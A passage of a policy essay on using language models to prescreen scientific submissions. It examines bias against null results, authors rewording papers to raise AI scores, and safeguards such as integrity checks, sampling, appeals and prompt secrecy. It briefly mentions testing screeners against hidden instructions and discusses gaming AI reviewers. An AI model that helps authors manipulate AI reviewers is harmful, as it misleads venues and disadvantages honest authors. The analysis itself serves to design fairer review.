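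They also compared models with scientists as judges of ideas. More than 5,000 authors rated hypotheses that models had generated from the authors' own papers. Three models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, then rated hypotheses using the same instructions. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any criterion. The scientists marked weak ideas harshly, whereas the models placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale.

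This leniency could protect null results at a venue with a fixed pass mark, since a model that passes almost everything will pass most of them too. It would protect them less at a venue that keeps only the top half of submissions, where even a small penalty could drop a paper below the cutoff. But these judges were given hypotheses rather than finished studies, and the comparison did not separate predictions of an effect from predictions of no effect.

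### Rubrics that reward contribution

*ReviewerGPT?* (2023) came closest to a direct test, using GPT-4, a closed model that newer ones have long since surpassed. The researchers wrote two abstracts about whether coffee changes people's walking speed. One described a study with 342 participants that just missed significance (p = 0.05001), and the other described a study with only 212 participants that just reached it (p = 0.04999). A p-value is the chance of data at least this extreme if there were no effect, and by convention a result below 0.05 is significant.

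GPT-4 chose the paper with the significant result all three times when prompted to accept the one with the greater scientific contribution and to use no other criterion. In one response, it wrote that the p-values were very close and the other study was larger, but that this did not change the conclusion under the stated criterion.

The two studies provide almost equally strong evidence against a zero effect, so the choice makes little scientific sense. But the test covered only one pair of abstracts and three answers, and the null result came first in the prompt, which may have influenced the choice. The pair also tests whether a model gives too much weight to the 0.05 threshold, not how it would treat a large, precise study that found an effect near zero.

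GPT-4 did better when both abstracts reported the same null result, with 1,332 participants and a p-value of 0.35. One abstract reported no evidence of an effect, and the other claimed to have "definitely proved" there was none. GPT-4 chose the careful version every time and explained the error in the other. The careful abstract also described its study as preregistered, which may have helped it, but GPT-4's explanation was about how the other abstract interpreted the result. So a model may interpret a null result correctly and still rank it lower because the rubric covers contribution.

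A rubric that doesn't score importance might remove much of the penalty for null results. The one Boos proposed for health sciences covers only rigour, statistics, clarity and citations. This may not be enough, because the result can influence scores for other qualities. The economists in Chopra's experiment gave null results lower marks for quality even though the methods were identical.

In a more recent study that included an open-weight model, Li and colleagues also looked at papers about the limitations of AI systems, such as studies of model failures, bias audits and tests of attacks. They matched each one with a paper that proposed a new method and had the same score from human reviewers. The open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the papers on limitations 0.31 points lower on average, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro each scored them 0.48 points lower. Repeated revision hardly helped,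 and the average DeepSeek score for these papers fell from 5.60 to 5.15 over five revisions.

However, these are not null results, since a paper that shows how to break a model's safeguards reports a successful attack. The models seem to have marked papers down for an unwelcome subject or a negative tone, and they might mark down null results too. Tone may matter more than subject, because human-written papers scored lower as negative words became more frequent in the abstract, while model-written papers, which kept a positive tone throughout, scored higher.

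There is also some evidence that a paper's results have little influence on a model's score. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested reviewers based on three closed Claude models with 60 recent papers. When five numbers in the text contradicted the rest of the paper, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores barely fell. Removing the experiments and every table lowered a paper's score by about 6 points out of 100 with Opus and 2.5 with Sonnet, and did not lower it with Haiku.

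If a model's assessment hardly changes when the evidence is removed, it may also hardly change when an estimate falls from 6.6 to 1.1. That would be good for null results but would make the model a poor tool for judging research. It would also mean the wording around the estimate matters more than the estimate itself, and authors can easily change the wording.

### Authors who recast or withhold null findings

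Authors already recast null results for human editors. In a survey by Emery and colleagues, a medical researcher in Denmark described sending a paper to about a dozen journals over more than two years. To get it published, its authors had to shift the angle from entirely null results to something less negative.

An author can often find a significant result to put first. If a treatment does nothing and the researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The author can then lead the abstract with that outcome and leave the other 19 for an appendix. With an open-weight screener, the author can score this version against one that leads with the null result before deciding which to submit.

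The recast version would not necessarily score higher, but exaggeration has worked on at least one model. In another of the *ReviewerGPT?* tests, GPT-4 chose a weaker abstract with bombastic language over a stronger one in two of three answers, though neither abstract reported a null result.

Polishing an abstract with a language model does not seem to remove null findings. Bao and colleagues had a model polish 100,000 arXiv abstracts from 2019 without changing their content, and the proportion of null statements stayed the same. An author who wants to hide a null result would probably have to ask for more than polishing.

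But null statements have become rarer in published abstracts since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bao and colleagues examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with at least one null statement had been rising before the release, perhaps because of reforms such as preregistration, in which researchers record their plans in advance. After the release it fell again, more sharply in medicine.

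Screening models probably did not cause this reversal, since few venues were using them to judge merit. Researchers may have taken more ideas from models that rarely propose null hypotheses, or moved to questions with large datasets, where significant results are easier to find. The analysis covers only abstracts and cannot identify the cause, but it suggests that null findings could become scarcer even if screeners treated them fairly.

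Withholding null results would be the hardest response to detect. Even if a venue finds that its screener passes null papers as often as others, authors who expect a penalty may be submitting only their strongest null results. The venue cannot see this in its own records, so it would have to compare submissions with a list of studies that researchers had begun, such as a registry of clinical trials.

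### How to test for a penalty

The claim that machine screening discourages null results is thus an inference from human behaviour, a few tests of closed models, and the lower scores that open-weight models give to papers about limitations. Testing it directly would not be difficult or expensive.

Researchers could start with 200 studies that each test one main hypothesis, choosing work published after the models' training ended. They would prepare four versions of each study:

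- a significant effect in the expected direction
- a significant effect in the opposite direction
- an estimate near zero with the same standard error
- an estimate near zero with a much larger standard error.

The first three would have the same methods, sample size and precision. The title, abstract, tables and discussion would all have to match the new result, because a contradiction could lower the score by itself. The wording should otherwise change as little as possible. In *Surface or Substance?*, a bachelor's thesis by Al-Amodi (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores fell by about 2 points out of 100 when the numbers were taken out of abstracts, so a null version with fewer numbers might score lower for that reason alone.

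Several open-weight models would then score every version a few times, using one rubric that includes contribution and another limited to rigour. The difference in score between the first and third versions would be the penalty for a null result. The second version's scores would show whether models mark down null results in particular or any result that contradicts the hypothesis. The fourth version should score lower than the third, because a good screener should detect imprecision.

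If the difference between two versions typically varied by about one point from study to study, 200 studies would be enough to estimate the average penalty to within about 0.14 points. The researchers should also report how many papers crossed the pass mark. Human reviewers would need to rate the same versions, because a model's penalty of 0.2 points could be smaller than theirs.

To study steering, the researchers could ask authors to revise the null versions for a higher score and give half of these authors access to the screener. If the half with access removed or buried the main finding more often, that would be evidence that the screener encourages recasting. Measuring withholding would take longer because it requires following real studies from the start.

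### Screening without the results

A model might also treat null results better than people do. The simplest way to do this is to have a program extract the research question and methods from each paper and pass only those to the model, so that it cannot penalise a paper for its results. An editor could assess papers this way too, but has often already seen the results in the abstract.

Hiding the results takes some care, because the title may reveal them, and so may a remark in the methods section about an extra analysis run after the first one failed. The venue also needs a model or person to check later that the conclusions follow from the data. The approach suits only research that tests a hypothesis. Nobody can judge a new theorem without seeing it, so the approach would be of limited use for much of what arXiv receives.

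If the model does see the results, the venue can at least measure its bias by running thousands of paired papers through its own copy of an open-weight model. Repeating Chopra's experiment on an editorial board would take hours of the editors' time, and they would soon guess its purpose. With the model, the venue can also change the rubric and run the papers again, or test whether removing p-values reduces the bias. Among the economists, the penalty to a null result's perceived quality was clearly smaller when the study reported a standard error instead of a p-value.

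How much a less biased model helps researchers with null results depends on whether it replaces a human filter or is added before one. Suppose human editors and referees accept 57% of significant studies and 43% of comparable null ones. If a model screened submissions first and passed 90% of the significant studies and 80% of the null ones, those shares would fall to about 51% and 34%, assuming its decisions were independent of theirs. Researchers with null results would then be worse off, even though the model is less biased than the people. They would gain only if the model took over a decision that people now make with more bias.

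Registered reports go further by removing the result from the decision to publish. Authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, and referees review the plan and can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, provided that the authors carry out the plan properly. Referees check this when the authors submit the finished paper.

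A comparison in psychology, cited by Lee and by Briggs and colleagues, found positive results in 96% of 152 standard papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. The registered-report format probably does not explain the whole difference, because researchers may choose it for riskier ideas or for replications they expect to fail. But the gap is much larger than the modest differences Briggs and colleagues found between preregistered and other studies. Preregistration alone does not guarantee publication, so authors can still withhold a disappointing result.

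A model could prescreen registered-report plans for missing details, such as the sample size or main outcome, and later compare the finished paper with the plan. An author would gain nothing at either stage by turning a null result into a positive one. Hiding a finished study's results from the model protects only the null findings that authors choose to submit, whereas a journal promises to publish a registered report before anyone knows what the study will find.

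## Ways to screen that leave authors less to gain from pleasing the model

A journal that accepts a registered report can no longer reward its authors for a positive result. Venues can also design prescreening so that it gives authors less reward for pleasing wording. One way to compare the designs is to ask what an author gains by changing the text and nothing else:

gain = value of reaching the referees × rise in the chance of reaching them

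Suppose reaching the referees is worth $200 to an author, and a rewrite raises the chance that a screening model passes the paper from 40% to 60%. If only papers that pass reach the referees, the rewrite is worth $40. A venue can reduce that value by asking the model about things that wording does not affect, or by giving the model less influence over what happens to the paper.

### Limiting the model to integrity checks

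If the model checks only for faults that rewording cannot fix, such as invented references, authors gain nothing by making their abstracts more impressive. To fix an invented reference, an author has to find a genuine source or drop the citation.

Some integrity checks are weaker. In 2025 Springer Nature ran a tool called Editor Evaluation on nearly half a million manuscripts, according to a survey of such tools by the Alignment journal, a planned journal for AI alignment research. Among other things, the tool checks for a data-availability statement, which an author can add even if nobody can obtain the data.

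*Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) separates integrity filtering from epistemic filtering, which uses machine-detectable signs to judge how good the science is. Integrity filters look for plagiarism and fake citations, and check whether the data and code reproduce the reported numbers. Failing these checks means a paper has a problem, but a poor paper can still pass them. Hullman found 23 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation that treated some detectable sign as a mark of quality, such as preregistration, statistical significance, successful replication or robustness to changes in the analysis.

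Hullman argues that none of these is a safe general filter. A real effect may fail to replicate because the study was too small to show it reliably. A false effect may also replicate every time. In machine learning, for example, a model can outscore other models in every rerun because its training data contained some of the test questions.

Researchers test robustness by rerunning an analysis in many reasonable ways and counting how often the result holds. Experts disagree about which ways are reasonable, and the analyses are not a random sample, so a result that holds in 80% of them is not 80% likely to be true. One version counts the analyses in which the result stays statistically significant, so a sound null result would score close to zero.

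These signs are harder to fake than confident prose, so authors would gain less from a rewrite if a screener used them. Hullman is more concerned that screening would lead authors to run the checks it rewards and spend less time on theory or better measurement. Mandatory preregistration would also penalise exploratory research, which accounts for much of the progress in machine learning.

She proposes that developers work out what a sign is worth for a particular decision:

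value of the sign = expected score of the best decision with it − expected score of the best decision without it

Her example uses a statistical model fitted to 100 psychology replication studies. A reviewer decides whether to flag each result, scoring 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. If the aim is to flag studies whose true effect is too weak relative to the noise, a reviewer who flags everything is right 79.4% of the time. Knowing either whether the result was significant or whether it replicated improves on that. If the aim is to flag estimates that point in the wrong direction, a reviewer who flags nothing is right 78.3% of the time, and neither piece of information helps. Even a non-significant estimate must therefore be more likely than not to point in the right direction, so it would usually be a mistake to flag its direction as wrong because it wasn't significant.

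### Whether a flooded venue can avoid judging merit

Integrity checks let through papers that are correct but not worth a referee's time. Reiter (2026), in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, reports that the computational linguistics journal TACL desk-rejects two thirds of its submissions in some months, partly for weak content. Reiter has had papers unfairly desk-rejected, including at TACL, and at first doubted the practice, but he changed his mind because of the rising number of submissions.

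Editors at *Organization Science* seem to make similar judgements. Carrigan, in *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn’t help you get them published*, quotes the journal's finding that desk rejection rates were nearly 30 percentage points higher for manuscripts with more than 30% AI text. The editors think this probably happened without anyone recognising the text as AI-written. If so, they rejected the papers for other reasons, and many would presumably have passed an integrity check.

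Text-based checks also miss much misconduct. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of automated research systems, found that a report can look flawless but have no basis, and that an automated evaluator could not reliably detect violations from the text, even with explicit guidance. A checker would need the record of what the system ran. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) cites benchmarks in which programs found far too few of the significant errors in manuscripts to be useful as filters.

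Lu and colleagues would have a model do the technical check and people judge the contribution. In their finance sample, the model's scores for correctness had almost no correlation with its scores for originality (0.05) or significance (−0.08), so a venue could use the correctness score without the other two. Screening for correctness alone would not reject many submissions at a leading finance journal, however, because most submitted papers are correct and the decision often depends on importance, according to a guide for referees that Lu and colleagues cite. The other informative score in their study was for exposition, which is what a rewrite changes.

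Editors may also desk-reject too few papers. *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025) models this as a result of journals sharing one pool of reviewers. A journal that sends out a weak paper benefits from the reports, while other journals share the resulting shortage of reviewer time.

### Faults that an editor can confirm

The Alignment journal plans to flag a problem only if someone could quote a paragraph or two of the paper, point out what is wrong, and have the editor confidently agree. These problems include factual errors, mathematical mistakes, unreliable inferences and neglect of standard counterarguments. Flagging the last two comes close to merit screening, but the editor can still judge each one from a short passage.

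At first, the model's findings will only inform the editor. If they prove accurate, the journal may later send flagged papers straight back to their authors with an explanation. Authors could resubmit after stating that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems. The journal acknowledges that this moves work from editors to authors, and considers that justified only if the faults are consistently real, significant and the authors' responsibility.

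Under this plan, authors gain little from changing their wording. Rephrasing the abstract doesn't remove a specific error, and an author who thinks the model is wrong can say so and resubmit. For the same reason, the plan would do little to stop someone who submits papers in bulk and confirms whatever the form asks.

The cost may also keep larger venues from copying the plan. The journal is considering reports from a commercial service that charges about $30 per report. Screening 40,400 papers a month at that price would cost about $1.2 million a month. The journal expects to need a cheaper check before this one if it receives a large number of bad submissions.

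Some journals use a model only after people have chosen the papers. Lu and colleagues report that *Econometrica* runs conditionally accepted papers through an AI tool that looks for technical and expository problems. *NEJM AI* tried two models as extra reviewers on clinical trials that several editors already thought likely to be accepted. Using a model this late gives authors almost no reason to write for it, but it also saves no prescreening time.

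### Flags and gates

If a model only flags papers, the value of a rewrite depends on how often the editor rejects flagged papers. In the $200 example, the value falls from $40 to $20 if the editor rejects half of them, but only to $38 if the editor rejects 95%.

Hullman expects flags to steer authors because editors are likely to defer to them. She cites studies in which people relied too heavily on AI advice, especially when they lacked the time or expertise to check it, and editors use screening models because they lack time. Even a sceptical editor will look first at whatever the model has highlighted. Hullman proposes that venues show reviewers examples of good papers that a warning sign wrongly casts doubt on and bad papers that it misses.

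An editor can look up a flag such as "Reference 14 does not exist", but will mostly just agree with one such as "soundness 2 out of 4". The Alignment journal also plans to give editors the results of plagiarism and AI-text detectors, but only as a prompt to look more closely. It plans to withhold any AI report from referees until they have submitted their own. Editors can similarly avoid being swayed by a flag if they note a provisional decision before opening it, but this uses up some of the time the flag was meant to save.

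### Reading a random sample of the rejected papers

Suppose a screening model rejects 500 papers in a month. To estimate how many it rejected wrongly, the venue's readers check a random sample of 50 and find 5 that were fit for review. That is 10% of the sample, so the best estimate for the whole month is 50 false rejections.

The estimate of 50 false rejections has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 18 to 106. If the readers had sampled 200 papers and found 20 good ones, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to roughly 35 to 70. A venue without time for 200 readings can combine samples from several months, as long as it has not changed the model or the pass mark during that period.

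Even a low rate of mistakes by the readers can distort the estimate of false rejections, because most of the papers they read are unfit. If they recognise every good paper but mistake 5% of the unfit ones for good, and they judge 10% of the sample to be good, that points to about 26 false rejections rather than 50. Having two readers per paper would help. The venue should also mix in some papers that the model passed, without telling the readers which ones they are, so that the readers don't simply agree with the model.

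The sample saves only the 5 papers that the readers find, and it does little to reduce the gain from rewriting. A good paper that fails the screen now has a one in ten chance of being read by a person, so the gain falls from $40 to $36. Sampling is more useful for detecting steering. If most of the good papers among the rejections have authors who did not polish the text for the model, the venue knows that its screener has begun to reward polishing.

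### Appeals

Appeals let a venue focus human review on rejected papers whose authors believe the model was wrong. If 50 of the 500 rejected papers are good, and authors appeal half of those and a fifth of the rest, the venue receives 115 appeals. At ten minutes each, a person needs about 19 hours to read them, compared with 83 hours for all 500 papers, and can rescue up to 25 good ones.

The half who do not appeal may well be students, newcomers and people unsure of their English. A venue can reduce this problem by letting authors appeal with a single click, but bulk submitters would use it too. Either way, whoever decides the appeal should read the paper and not just the letter, since a language model can write a persuasive letter as easily as it can rewrite an abstract.

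Bhargava and colleagues insist that authors be able to see and contest the AI's evaluation. But seeing the model's reasons can also help authors tailor their next paper to the model.

### Several models, or a different one each time

Using several models protects authors against one model's odd mistakes, as in Boos's rule that at least two of three models must mark a paper down. The venue is still vulnerable to a rewrite that works on all of them, and using several models may make such a rewrite more valuable.

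Averaging several screeners' scores can increase the advantage a paper gets from rewriting. With one screener whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the 0.45-point gain that Baumann and colleagues found from rewriting lifts a middling paper above about 77% of the others. If the venue averages three such screeners, whose scores correlate as strongly as two models' scores did in that experiment, some of the differences between them cancel out and the standard deviation falls to about 0.49. A gain that all three share does not cancel, so the rewritten paper ranks above about 82%. This assumes that the rewrite works equally well on each model, but the GPT models in the experiment tended to respond more strongly than Claude.

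A venue could instead send a paper to a person whenever the models disagree. This would help an unusual paper that one model rates highly and another does not, but a rewrite that every model rates highly would still get through.

Changing models between rounds has a similar limit. An author who has tested a draft hundreds of times on last year's screener still benefits from changes that suit models in general, and loses only the benefit of those that suited that one model. The venue could also pick a model at random from a pool of open-weight models after the deadline, so that authors would have to write for the whole pool.

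Each change of model makes screening less fair, because models score on different scales. Before using a new model, the venue should run it on a fixed set of old papers and adjust the pass mark. It should also keep a copy of the old model for late appeals.

### Whether to publish the prompt

Baumann and colleagues set three requirements for using AI in peer review at scale:

- The venue must test whether people can manipulate the system, both with hidden instructions and with ordinary automated rewriting. A system that anyone can easily game should not influence acceptance.
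- The venue must show that the system is accurate, with an acceptable rate of false positives. Baumann and colleagues cite rates as high as 35% for current tools that look for errors in papers.
- The organisers should publish the prompts, the model versions and how the system fits into the review process.

The third requirement addresses current practice. ICLR 2026 used language models to screen papers before review, according to Baumann and colleagues, but conferences rarely disclose such automation.

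Lu and colleagues give advice that seems to conflict with this. They warn that authors may optimise manuscripts for the model's scores, and conclude that a journal should keep the prompt and the model "under its own control". A journal that runs its own copy of an open-weight model and decides when to change it has that control even if it publishes everything. But publishing everything does nothing to prevent authors from optimising for the scores, so Lu and colleagues may well have confidentiality in mind. AAAI's unpublished prompts are a clearer example of secrecy.

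If the screening prompt is published, outsiders can run it and show, for instance, that it marks down null results, which helps protect authors whom the screener treats unfairly. Keeping the prompt secret helps scores reflect quality, because authors cannot tailor their papers to it until they work it out from the screener's decisions. Secrecy also protects authors who do not rewrite their papers from losing out to those who would.

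If a system meets Baumann's first requirement, the venue can publish its prompt with little risk. If it fails, Baumann and colleagues would not let it influence decisions, whether or not the prompt is published. Hullman thinks that no system will ever pass in the strong sense, because scientific quality does not reduce to a small set of stable signs. She is probably right, but she is less fair when she writes that Baumann and colleagues would allow AI review once someone shows that it cannot be gamed, since they call resistance to gaming necessary but not sufficient. Like them, she accepts AI for simple checks such as finding fake references, where publishing the prompt carries little risk for the venue.

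For merit scores, a conference can get most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing the prompt only after the decisions. Before the deadline, it publishes the criteria, the list of possible models, the results of its gaming tests and a digital fingerprint of the prompt. Once the prompt is public, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the conference did not alter it, and can rerun the screening. The next round uses a new prompt.

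This works less well for journals, because authors submit all year and the journal would have to replace its prompt regularly. A journal could let a few outside auditors see the current prompt in confidence. Authors would then have to trust the auditors, but that is better than trusting only the journal.

### Leaving the screening to people

The organisers of SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, write in the *SocArXiv AI Policy* (2026) that they make human assessments, "which we do not defer to automated systems". The server's director, Philip Cohen, adds that they will not enter a technological arms race. They promise to strive for fairness, but they don't promise to apply the rules as consistently as an algorithm would.

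The policy allows authors to use language models for translation, copy-editing and data analysis if they disclose it, but forbids using generated text verbatim. Moderators look for red flags such as grand theories with fanciful equations, fake empirical research, and papers split into many short sections with bullet points. They can put a suspicious paper on hold and move on to papers that look more human-written. The policy also allows assessment of qualities such as phoniness "by machine or by moderator perception".

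Authors can also tailor papers to human moderators. Anyone who reads the policy can turn the bullet points into paragraphs, and SocArXiv's organisers expect language models to learn the published rules and produce papers that comply with the letter of them. But authors cannot test drafts on a moderator beforehand, so they have to guess which changes will work.

This protection takes moderators' time. SocArXiv's *Moderation Policy* sets a target of posting papers within three days, subject to volume. In November 2025, SocArXiv had to stop accepting most papers about AI for about three months, partly to relieve its moderators. Researchers with sound theoretical work on AI had to submit it elsewhere during that period, although SocArXiv still considered some empirical studies case by case.

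*Peer Review 2027*, a working paper that came out of a meeting of social science journal editors, also treats evaluation as a job for people. Its four scenarios, as the newsletter Scalene (2026) lists them, are:

- "Let it Rip"
- "Shut It Down"
- "Only Editors and Reviewers Get To Use AI"
- "Increase AI Production, Increase Human Evaluation"

Scalene calls the last one the most likely, while Munger, who hosted the meeting, says in a post also titled *Peer Review 2027* that it is the one he and his co-authors advocate. He argues that a ban on authors' use of AI would not last, because each author has too much to gain by breaking it and detection is too uncertain. The rule against plagiarism, by contrast, holds because a match with an earlier text proves the violation. The editors would therefore let authors use AI, hold reviewers to stricter standards, and put more money and prestige into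 evaluation. Models could still do concrete tasks such as checking whether a paper's code reproduces its results.

This plan leaves authors little to gain from pleasing a model because no model judges their work. Its weakness is the difficulty of finding enough reviewers. Munger himself says individual scientists have an incentive to shirk reviewing, and giving reviewers more prestige would take years to change that. He expects that even with more human effort, journals may need to limit submissions.

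### Who pays under caps and fees

Submission caps and fees do not favor any particular wording, but if a venue still screens with a model, rewriting a paper to suit that model still raises its chance of passing. An author who can submit only two papers a month, as at arXiv, has even more reason to polish each one.

A cap on submissions per author restricts productive authors, whether they run a busy laboratory or generate papers automatically. Hullman reports in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that the journal TMLR used to receive about 500 submissions every 60 days, now receives that many every 19 days, and has announced quotas for each author. Munger and his co-authors do not yet endorse hard caps, because of the harm to scientific production. Caps could also reduce the number of null results submitted, since authors who must choose among their papers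 may hold back the ones they expect to be rejected.

A submission fee charges authors for each paper they send. If reaching the referees is worth $200 to an author, a $25 fee deters someone whose paper has a one in ten chance of getting there, but not someone with an even chance. A person with forty generated manuscripts would pay $1,000. Each fee would also cover ten minutes of a screener's time at $150 an hour, whereas a cap or a ban raises no money. Fees are hardest on researchers without funding, and Munger suggests exempting them, though someone would then have to check who qualifies.

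A model gate burdens authors least when they submit, but it greatly harms those whose papers it wrongly stops, and the venue may never learn about that harm. Flags and human screening shift more of the burden to editors and moderators, and to everyone who waits longer for a decision.

The table compares the main designs. "Exposure to steering" refers mainly to what an author can gain through wording.

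| Design | Staff time saved | Exposure to steering | Effect on null results | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model rejects papers on merit | Most | High | Possible penalty, which hiding the results from the model would reduce | Most untrained open-weight models sort papers poorly, and rewriting raises closed models' scores |
| A model checks integrity only | Some, but people must still judge importance | Low | Probably little, if significance is not a criterion | Publishers use such checks widely, but text-based checks miss many faults |
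| A model flags merit problems for an editor | Some, and less if the editor reads carefully | Depends on how often the editor follows the flag | Possible penalty, smaller if the editor thinks independently | AAAI-26 tested advisory reviews, not prescreening |
| A merit gate with sampling and appeals | Most, minus the time for rereading | Slightly lower than for a gate alone | Sampling can reveal a penalty | Calculations only |
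| Several or changing models | Most | High for edits that please all the models | Unknown | Rewriting worked on all three closed models that Baumann and colleagues tested |
| People screen everything | None | Some, but authors cannot rehearse | People also penalise null results | SocArXiv has adopted this, but has published no error rates |
| Caps or fees | Depends on how many papers they deter | Unchanged if a model still screens | Authors may hold back null results | arXiv's submissions still rose in the first month of its cap |
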